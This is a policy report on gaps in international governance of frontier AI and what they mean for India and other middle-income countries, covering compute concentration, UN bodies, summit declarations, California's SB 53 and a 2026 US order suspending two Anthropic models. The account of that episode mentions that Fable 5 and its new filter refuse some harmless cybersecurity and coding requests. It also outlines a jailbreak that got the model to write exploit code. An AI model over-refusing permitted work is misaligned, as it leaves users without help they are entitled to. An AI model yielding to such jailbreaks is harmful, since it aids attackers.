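# Gaps in the international governance of advanced AI and what they mean for India and other middle-income countries

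## Who builds advanced AI and what India supplies to it

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, usually called frontier models. One such model can write software, summarise a court judgment and work through a chemistry problem, and other companies build products on top of it. The companies that train frontier models, called frontier developers, are nearly all American or Chinese, but their models have users almost everywhere. No international body can limit what these companies train, inspect their models, or guarantee other countries access to them.

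India has a very large number of AI users but no frontier developer. Decisions that matter to its hospitals, software exporters and security services therefore fall to foreign companies, and then to their host countries (the countries whose laws they answer to first). Some of these decisions are governance gaps, meaning that they affect dozens of countries at once but no shared rule or body covers them. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya face similar problems.

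### Why almost all frontier developers are in two countries

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts a huge body of text, images and code well. This takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ of these operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer.

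By a rough calculation, reaching the line of 10²⁶ operations takes thousands of chips. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, so one chip would need 10¹¹ seconds, or a little over 3,000 years. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 11,600 H100s running constantly at full speed. Real clusters run well below full speed, so the true number is two or three times higher. A hundred days is realistic because leading models train for longer than that, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The training runs in its data that used the most compute drew more than 100 megawatts.

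Few companies can make the chips. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists several steps in the supply chain at which one company has 80 percent or more of the world market. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs AI chips. Stanford HAI gives Nvidia a smaller share, about two-thirds of installed AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. TSMC manufactures almost every leading design, whichever company it comes from. The Netherlands and Taiwan therefore have leverage over AI training even though neither hosts a frontier developer, while India has no comparable leverage.

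Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, The Next Web (2026) reported. These figures exclude state money, which counts for more in China. Ownership of compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models, is even more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

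Skilled staff are also scarce and concentrated where the chips and money are. The United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), although the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. The lead may last because developers increasingly need access to today's frontier models to produce the next ones, according to the United Nations panel.

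Counts of finished models follow the same pattern. The panel credits American institutions with 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions with 35 and the rest of the world with 13. Stanford HAI counts 50 for the United States, 30 for China, five for South Korea and one each for a few other countries. The two counts probably differ because editors keep adding models to the database Stanford uses. Both overstate how many countries are at the frontier, since a model can enter Stanford's list for its historical interest or its citations. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues estimate that both fall below the 10²⁶ compute line.

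China's record suggests that a country can come close to the frontier with a small fraction of the leader's hardware. Since 2022, about 72 percent of new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Yet in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in Stanford HAI's comparison. This offers latecomers only limited comfort, because all other countries share the remaining 18 percent of new compute.

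### Four points at which a government can act

Governments can try to influence a frontier model when a company trains it, when the company releases it, when customers seek access to it, and when people use it. A country without a frontier developer has more power at each of these stages than at the one before.

| Point | What someone decides there | Who decides | What a country without a frontier developer can do |
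| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | How large the model is, what data goes in, which dangerous abilities to remove | The developer, under the host country's law | Very little directly |
| Release | Whether the model leaves the company, when, and in what form | The developer, under the host country's law | Set conditions for sale in its own market |
| Access | Which customers and countries may have it, and on what terms | The developer, its cloud suppliers and the host country | Bargain as a buyer or refuse to buy; it cannot compel supply |
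| Use | What a bank, hospital, platform or ministry does with it | The user, under local law | Nearly everything its courts and regulators can enforce |

The early decisions constrain the later ones. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer decides once, in one place. The images can then appear in any country the model reaches, where the police can act only against the person who made or shared them. Private companies make most of the early decisions. They produced 91 percent of the notable models of 2025, and the United Nations panel observes that they often make the choices about safeguards, access and the release of new capabilities.

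The release of a model does not guarantee continued access to it. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI sorted by type of release, 45 were available through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to a model while the model itself stays on the developer's servers. The developer of such a model can later raise the price, cut off a customer or leave a country. The host country can also restrict access through an export control, a government order that limits which foreigners may receive a good, technology or service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run a copy. Nobody can then take the model away from its users, whether they are an Indian hospital or a criminal. The United Nations panel counts the hospital's continued access as an advantage for national sovereignty and the criminal's as a gap in security.

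Schwab and colleagues examined existing law in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including India, and concluded that none can regulate the stage at which a model's capabilities are set. These governments can regulate the companies that deploy models, the agencies that buy them, the platforms that carry their output, and the banks that regulators already supervise. Of the 127 AI prohibitions in the study, 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability, and 13 an outcome.

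The European Union and South Korea are partial exceptions. Both have passed laws that impose binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and some of those duties depend on how much compute was used in training. A legislature can therefore regulate how foreign companies build their models even if it has no frontier developer at home, but its rules are harder to enforce because the company, its staff and its servers may all be abroad.

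### Middle-income countries and AI middle powers

Every July, the World Bank sorts economies into income groups by gross national income per person in the previous calendar year. Middle-income countries are those in the two middle groups. For the year to June 2027, the lower-middle group runs from $1,176 to $4,635 and the upper-middle group from $4,636 to $14,375, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026).

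India and Kenya are lower-middle-income countries in the World Bank's July 2026 classification, while Brazil and Indonesia are upper-middle-income (*World Bank Economy Classification by Country*, 2026). Viet Nam and the Philippines moved into the upper-middle-income group that month (World Bank, *Who moves up and why?*, 2026). Goreja (2026) reported in the *Business Standard* that SBI Research expects India to follow around 2030, with income per person near $4,000. That is below the current threshold, which the World Bank raises with inflation, so the date looks optimistic.

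Income per person gives some idea of what a government can afford but is a poor guide to a country's influence over AI. China is an upper-middle-income country and hosts several frontier developers. Togo entered the lower-middle-income group in 2026 mainly because new census results cut its population estimate by 11.7 percent, which raised its estimated income per person but did not change its standing with AI companies.

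The term "AI middle power" is meant to describe a country's influence. Earlier writers on AI governance reserved it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues drop the income requirement and define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model where it is made, but whose market, regional influence or law-making gives it some leverage over how models are deployed and what their developers must demonstrate. The older definition would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, where legislators are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the study. The new definition groups together very different countries, such as Switzerland and Kenya, which face the same problem with foreign models but have very different budgets for dealing with it.

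India is both an AI middle power and a lower-middle-income country. Developers want to serve its market, but if they stopped, India would have less public money per citizen than richer countries to build a substitute.

### The claim in *India's AI Gambit*

*India's AI Gambit*, a paper for the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group (Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty, 2026), makes the case for using India's position. It appeared in January 2026, a month before India hosted an international AI summit. Pankaj Saran, a former deputy national security adviser and the convenor of another think tank, NatStrat, wrote the foreword. The paper draws on an online meeting that NatStrat and the media platform Founding Fuel held in July 2025 for almost 90 people from Indian policy, business and civil society.

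Since 2018 the Indian government has worked under the slogan "AI for All", which in practice means applications for farming, health, schools and public services. Waslekar and colleagues want to keep this focus and add what they call "Sovereignty, Science and Security". They argue that a country which only applies other people's models will depend on them in everything from defence to health, and may lose access to them in a crisis.

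In his foreword, Saran writes that India can "legitimately demand responsible behaviour" from the leading AI companies and countries because it provides them with many customers and a lot of talent and data. He also writes that missing or unstable global control of advanced AI will have major consequences for India.

The United Nations panel lists computing power, data and engineering talent as the main inputs to AI models. India supplies data and talent, and Indian customers help pay for the computing power. Waslekar and colleagues put India among the top users of ChatGPT, credit it with about a fifth of the world's data and cite estimates that it has more than a million AI workers. All these figures need checking before anyone uses them in negotiations.

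"Legitimately" concerns fairness, but the paper also claims that India, as a major customer, has "tremendous power" over the trade in advanced models. That claim needs different evidence, because a supplier can have every right to make a demand and still be refused. India has power only if it can withhold something that the companies would miss more than India would miss their models. It cannot, for instance, withdraw engineers who have already moved to California.

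Saran's second claim depends on which consequences one means. He names models that could help terrorists make biological or chemical weapons, models that could undermine cybersecurity, and future models that people may struggle to control. Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan, a technology ethicist whom Waslekar and colleagues quote at length, instead sees India's risks in biased data, misuse of surveillance, opaque governance and fragile supply chains, and considers talk of human extinction speculative. Both lists include harms that begin with decisions made abroad. The United Nations panel describes most member states as dependent on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt.

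The two claims are also in tension. As Indian companies and ministries rely more on foreign models, their business becomes more valuable to the developers, but withdrawing it would also hurt India more. Waslekar and colleagues hope that India can use its market leverage to gain autonomy, but each new contract could make a threat to leave less believable.

An Indian government that wants to know which of these is happening first has to find out which international rules already bind frontier developers and what gaps those rules leave. Next it has to measure India's exposure to the loss of access, to the dangers of models that others built and tested, and to effects on jobs, exports and tax. It has to choose its response last, whether national law, home-built models, foreign partners or a new international institution, because each takes money or goodwill, and nobody can say how much to commit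 until the exposures have been measured.

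## Finding out which international rules exist and where they stop

Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, reports that the non-profit Global Partners Digital had counted more than 50 international initiatives on AI governance by October 2023, nearly a quarter of them inside the UN system. Governments have added several more since then. Very few of these initiatives could stop a company from training or releasing a model, and an official in New Delhi cannot tell which ones could from their titles or from the number of countries behind them.

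### Five questions to ask of each instrument

1. Whom does it bind? When governments sign a declaration, OpenAI takes on no duty. When OpenAI makes a promise, its competitors take on none.
2. What act does it cover? Training, release, access and use are separate decisions, and a rule about use leaves a developer free to train what it likes.
3. Who checks? If only the developer can see the test results, nobody outside can tell whether it has kept its word.
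4. What follows a breach? The answer may be a fine, a lawsuit, bad publicity or nothing.
5. Who has a vote? A government that arrives after others have written the text can accept it or stay out, but it will struggle to change it.

All five questions have an answer for nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to divert nuclear material to bombs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they comply, and the agency's 35-member board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. India never signed the treaty but has long held a seat on that board. No international instrument on advanced AI comes close to this. The table gives the answers for the main ones, with California's law in the last row for comparison.

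| Instrument | Whom it binds | What act it covers | Who checks | What follows a breach | Who has a vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | Nobody | None; it reviews evidence | Nobody | Nothing | Its 40 experts agree the text |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nobody | None; it is a meeting | Nobody | Nothing | Every UN member has an equal seat, but there are no rules to vote on |
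| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Nobody | General aims for sharing and using AI | Nobody | Nothing | The governments that negotiated it |
| Company commitments, Seoul 2024 and New Delhi 2026 | Nobody in law | Seoul: limits on dangerous abilities. New Delhi: data on use, and tests in more languages | The companies | Bad publicity | The companies and the summit's host |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nobody | Methods of evaluation | Nobody | Nothing | Ten members, including Kenya but not India |
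| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | Nobody in law | Managing risk throughout a model's life | Readers of voluntary company reports | Bad publicity | The G7 |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Mainly the use of AI by public bodies | National overseers and a conference of member states | Remedies under national law, diplomatic pressure | States that ratify it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Frontier developers | Publishing safety plans, reporting serious incidents | State officials | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | California's legislature |

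### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created both UN bodies in 2025 with a single resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence for governments. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) by ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, which helps run the Dialogue. The chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Eight members are from African countries, two each from the United States and China, and one, Balaraman Ravindran, from India. The panel's mandate is scientific, so it can describe dangers but cannot prescribe rules. It published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects its first full report in 2027.

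Much of the United Nations panel's preliminary report concerns unequal capacity. The panel says the divide between countries includes not only access to AI tools but also domestic computing power, trained people, and officials who understand the technology well enough to regulate it. It cites the UN trade and development agency's count that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. India has a strategy and a seat in many of these discussions, so by these measures it is well ahead of most countries in its income group.

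India is much less unusual in its limited ability to check AI models. Most rich governments lack the technical staff to keep up. According to the panel, frontier developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess, and concludes that assurance about AI "largely depends on developer goodwill". Doubling an Indian regulator's budget would therefore still leave it relying on documents that the developer selected.

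The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the political half of the arrangement, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 people took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) cites lower figures from the co-chairs, 2,200 people from over 100 countries, which may be lower because the co-chairs gave them before the final count. By either count, it was one of the most widely attended meetings of governments on AI so far.

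The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas of "emerging convergence" listed in the co-chairs' summary. Participants broadly agreed that AI could help development if countries build capacity as well as access, that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits, that human rights, and children especially, need protection, and that no government or company can govern AI alone. These points do not commit developers or host countries to anything.

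Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, make the sharpest criticism in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They argue that the UN has no legal authority to turn the talks into enforceable commitments, and that researchers had already documented many of the harms under discussion. They add that delegates hardly discussed AI in warfare or domestic surveillance, for which governments themselves would be answerable. They want the next session, in New York in May 2027, to separate questions that still need debate from harms with enough evidence to justify mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits. That would be a large change, because some UN member governments oppose any such limits.

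### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summit series began outside the UN, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* traces how its focus changed. At Bletchley, governments discussed extreme risks from frontier models, and the meeting led to the first AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate advanced models. The Seoul summit in 2024 produced links between the institutes and, separately, a set of promises from companies. The Paris summit in 2025 broadened the agenda to the public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the main subject was how to spread AI and use it for development.

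New Delhi was the first of these summits held in the global South. Delegates came from about 118 countries, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. After the meeting, endorsements of the final declaration rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Sengupta counted 92 in March. These totals include international organisations.

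The declaration has seven headings, which the organisers named "Chakras". According to MeriTalk, they cover wider access to the resources for building AI, growth that benefits society, security and trust, scientific research, the use of AI to empower people, training, and systems that are efficient and hard to disrupt. The declaration's motto is a Sanskrit phrase meaning "welfare for all, happiness for all", and its principles include respect for national sovereignty, according to *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site. *India's AI ambition faces structural limits*, an opinion article in The Tribune, points out that governments "take note" and "recognise" in the declaration. It contains no duty for them to report on what they do, no provision for verification, and no named institution to carry it out.

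The New Delhi declaration does not oblige its signatories to do anything, which helps explain why the United States, China, Iran and Russia all signed it. The United States had declined to sign the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier. Its delegation in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI, The Tribune reported, but it could sign the declaration without contradicting that position. The declaration was a diplomatic success for India and may make later agreements easier to start, but an Indian ministry could not rely on it in a dispute with a developer.

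Companies' own promises have also changed from summit to summit. In Seoul, developers agreed to identify in advance which abilities would be too dangerous and to plan what they would do if a model developed them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all signed, but Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to do so, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies instead agreed to study how people really use AI and "generate evidence that supports policymaking", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. They also agreed to work on how well models perform across languages and cultures. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed alongside the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI'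 pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

The second set is not clearly weaker than the Seoul promises. The UN panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, so better testing in Indian languages would address a safety problem that the Seoul promises did not mention. But neither set gives outsiders a way to check compliance, and a developer could publish flattering data on Hindi and nothing on Santali without breaking any rule.

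### The institute network, the G7 code and a European treaty

Ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

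India does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. The Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, two months after the network's launch. The network planned to meet at the New Delhi summit a year later. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) listed the same ten members when it described the network's next gathering, in Seoul that summer. India's late start may explain why it was not a founding member, but not why it is still not a member.

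What a country loses by staying outside the network depends on what members get. The founders describe themselves in their mission statement as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), and they compare methods of evaluation. They cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release. An Indian tester would gain contacts and an early look at methods that may later become standards. Members also bring their own interests. The American institute intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it. Sengupta describes Kenya's membership as symbolic progress but reports concern that the shared tests may still fit poorly with the languages and social conditions of countries like it.

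Before the New Delhi summit, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an American non-profit, reported plans for an alternative, a Global South Network on AI Safety and Evaluation led by Digital Futures Lab, where Aneja and Gupta work. A "Global South Network for Trustworthy AI", possibly the same project under another name, helped run sessions in Geneva in July. The new network could test models for local uses that the older one neglects, but it would depend even more on the access developers give it.

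The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies started under Japan's presidency in 2023, deals more directly with what happens inside companies. Its code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI covers a model's whole life, including the period before release. Companies can publish reports in a common format on how they manage risk. An Indian bank choosing between two models could compare these reports, which the New Delhi Declaration would not let it do. However, companies decide whether to report and what to include, and India has no vote on the questions because it is not a G7 member.

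Only one of the international instruments on the list is a treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, count 16 signatories by July 2025. Sengupta lists 46 member states and 36 others as signatories, but 46 is the Council's full membership, so 16 is much more plausible. A state that signs is not bound until it ratifies the treaty, which takes effect only after five states have ratified it.

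States that ratify the treaty must make sure that their public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each state can choose between applying the treaty's duties directly and taking other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence or most research and development on systems not yet available for use, and states can exempt activities that protect national security. A developer could therefore train a very dangerous model in a state that had ratified the treaty without the treaty applying until the model's release.

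No South Asian state helped negotiate the convention. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay were the only participants from what Okolo and Raji call the Global Majority, meaning countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania with a history of economic marginalisation. Okolo and Raji note that countries outside Europe can join. But a state that took no part in the drafting, such as India, must wait until the treaty is in force and then receive an invitation, to which all existing parties must agree.

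### What host-country law does for people abroad

Binding duties on American frontier developers come from American law, and the most specific are currently in a state law, California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model and summarise its risk assessments. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

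California's law gives people in India some protection. They can read the published plans as easily as Californians can. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and the victims need not be American. Developers also tend to build one set of safeguards for all markets, so a precaution they adopt because of the law may also apply in India.

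The protection has limits that matter more outside California. Incident reports go to Californian officials, who may pass them to other American authorities but have no duty to warn a foreign government. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, so an Indian victim would need other grounds to sue. The threshold also leaves out harms that build up one person at a time, such as bad medical advice in Bhojpuri or a wave of small frauds. These harms are more likely to affect users abroad, where the developer's safeguards fit less well. The UN panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile money.

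Congress may go further. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three major proposals, none of them law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
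- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

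If Congress passed the Schiff bill, a US official could keep a dangerous model from users everywhere by refusing to approve it, a power no international body has. That official would answer to American voters, and so would have strong reasons to check whether a model could help attack an American power grid but few to check how it behaves in Marathi. Liability could help people abroad more, but only if American courts counted them as third parties and they could afford to sue in the United States.

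China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China, and Article 2 expressly excludes services that companies do not offer to that public. A Chinese developer can therefore serve customers in Jakarta without following these measures. The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies, but only for what they do in the EU market or what affects people there.

### Why the gap persists

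The United States can already regulate its own developers whenever it wants. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that the country therefore has no incentive to let an international agreement constrain them. American conduct in 2026 fits this argument. Aneja and Gupta observe that after the refusal in New Delhi, the United States took at most a marginal part in the Geneva Dialogue. An American negotiator might still want an agreement because no American law can restrain a developer in Beijing.

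That trade fails over verification. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to a model's confidential parameters and training. Without verification, the United States would be slowing its own companies in return for promises it could not check, and China would face the same problem. Each also believes that the first to reach much more powerful AI could gain a lasting advantage, so each sees a potentially enormous loss if the other cheats. A friendlier government in Washington would not remove this obstacle.

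China and the United States have each been forming their own international groups on AI. China set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai with 29 participating countries, but India did not join, according to The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026). India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, during its own AI summit, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). BRICS, which includes both India and China, has its own declaration on AI governance.

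Secrecy would make international rules hard to write even if countries were on good terms. Regulators mostly rely on what developers report or on voluntary access, and companies treat training data, model designs and safety results as their property. Some of this secrecy protects the public, since details of an unfixed weakness would help attackers, but secrecy also keeps governments from learning what they would need to know to regulate. Public funding is also much smaller than the companies' budgets. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than major AI companies spend in a week.

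The companies' position on international rules is ambiguous. The Tribune reported that leading AI firms in New Delhi called for international coordination while their home government was refusing it. Chatham House says the industry has commercial reasons to resist costly rules, and notes that the digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels rose by over 50 percent in four years. Both accounts can be true, because a company can sincerely favour a rule that applies to all its rivals and still oppose one that would apply to it first.

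Developing countries have also contributed to the gap. Chatham House finds that many of them put access to infrastructure, data and compute ahead of regulation, because they depend on American or Chinese technology and worry about being left behind. The consultation before the Geneva Dialogue supports this. According to ITU, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the more than 1,500 written submissions, while most other groups put safety first.

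If Kenya or India pressed for limits on frontier training and succeeded, every country would share the extra safety. If it failed, it alone might have annoyed the supplier of its hospitals' software. So each government has a reason to wait for another to ask. UN bodies that work by consensus add to the problem, because even the least willing member has to accept the text. Chatham House suspects that serious rules will come only after a crisis, once doing nothing is worse for governments than agreeing. Governments would then have to write the rules quickly, and those that could already test a model would have a large advantage in the negotiations.

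### Whose priorities the rules reflect

Okolo and Raji argue that Western governments and companies have shaped the institutions so far and that the priorities of the Global Majority have been left out, so they would object to the claim that developing countries simply chose access. Their clearest example is the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which names environmental damage, including electronic waste and data centres' water use, as one of four main kinds of risk. It does so partly because African countries have long experience of pollution from foreign mining and oil companies. The strategy also lists risks to African values and indigenous knowledge. The EU AI Act sorts systems by how dangerous their uses are, and a government that copies it may end up with a law that doesn't cover the risks people in its own region fear most.

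The two authors also set a standard for inclusion, which is that countries should help originate the rules. Being invited to the sidelines of a meeting or asked to sign a finished text does not count. By this standard, India was not included in the Council of Europe convention or the Hiroshima process. It was included in the New Delhi summit, since it set the agenda, but the summit produced nothing binding, so a role in drafting is not enough by itself.

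The UN process has arguably begun to correct the imbalance. Every government had an equal seat in Geneva, and one of the two chairs came from a small Central American country. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta, and the organisers asked participants how the Dialogue should work. The results also show some influence from governments, whose first choice, capacity, features in two of the co-chairs' four points. Okolo is connected to this process because she is a policy specialist at the UN's digital office, as AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) notes, and that office is part of the Dialogue's secretariat.

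The same consultation suggests that the Global Majority does not have a single set of priorities. Civil society groups sent the largest share of submissions, and many of them were probably African or Asian groups that put safety ahead of the capacity their governments wanted. Even "safety" has no agreed meaning. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, writes from Nairobi that the UN Secretary-General's call in Geneva for countries to align their testing assumed they already agreed on what safety is. An Indian delegation could fairly claim to speak for a large developing country and still disagree with the Indian researchers attending with it, some of whom want enforceable limits on the companies their government is trying to attract.

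## Measuring the risk of losing access to foreign models

No international instrument requires a developer or its host country to keep supplying a model to customers abroad. In June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models. Within hours nobody in India or anywhere else could use either model, and the more widely available one stayed off for nineteen days. The episode is good evidence of how a country can lose access, but much weaker evidence of how much harm a longer cutoff would do.

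### Nineteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and refused many requests about cybersecurity, including some harmless ones. Mythos 5 refused fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners, who used it to find weaknesses in software before attackers did.

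The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, before 3 a.m. on Saturday in New Delhi. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it ordered the company to suspend access to two models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

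The government cited national security. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to bypass its safeguards. Officials feared that hostile users could also jailbreak the model and use it for hacking. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

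Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the faults, and that this turned up a few minor weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness. Anthropic later gave the same task to several other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded. The company argued that new releases would stop across the industry if governments recalled a model over every such finding. Bracy writes that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the White House to lift the order because it took good tools away from defenders.

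Anthropic had a stake in the result of its own tests, but the government's letter gave no details to check them against. The Commerce Department's testing centre later examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The safeguards were therefore probably not weak in general. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether this particular hole was dangerous on 12 June.

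Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those companies to restore it on their clouds. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when to give the company's foreign partners access to Mythos 5.

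Fable 5 also came back slightly changed. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. An Indian software company that had tested the model on 10 June would have had to test it again in July.

### What the cut did in India

The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend* reports that India accounts for 5.8 percent of the use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's website for the public, second only to the United States. On 11 June, the day before the order, India's largest exporter of software services, Tata Consultancy Services, announced a partnership with Anthropic. It planned to train 50,000 employees on Claude and set up a dedicated business unit. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest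 argument* described the deal as "in limbo" after the order.

That was probably too strong, because the deal concerned Claude in general and most Claude models still worked. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, hardly long enough for a bank or hospital to build anything important on it. The OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies*, an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, classes the episode as a hazard, meaning harm was plausible but had not happened. The entry was generated automatically from press reports, so it may miss losses that the press did not cover.

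The order did reveal a risk particular to India's software industry. Many Indian engineers in America hold temporary work visas, and for this purpose a foreign national is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so they would have lost access along with their colleagues in Bengaluru. The Next Web reported that Vijay Rayapati, chief executive of the software company Atomicwork, raised the problem of Indian companies with teams in several countries. If a model's developer could sort users by nationality, the American members of such a team could keep using a model that the Indian members could not, and clients might then prefer teams with fewer Indians.

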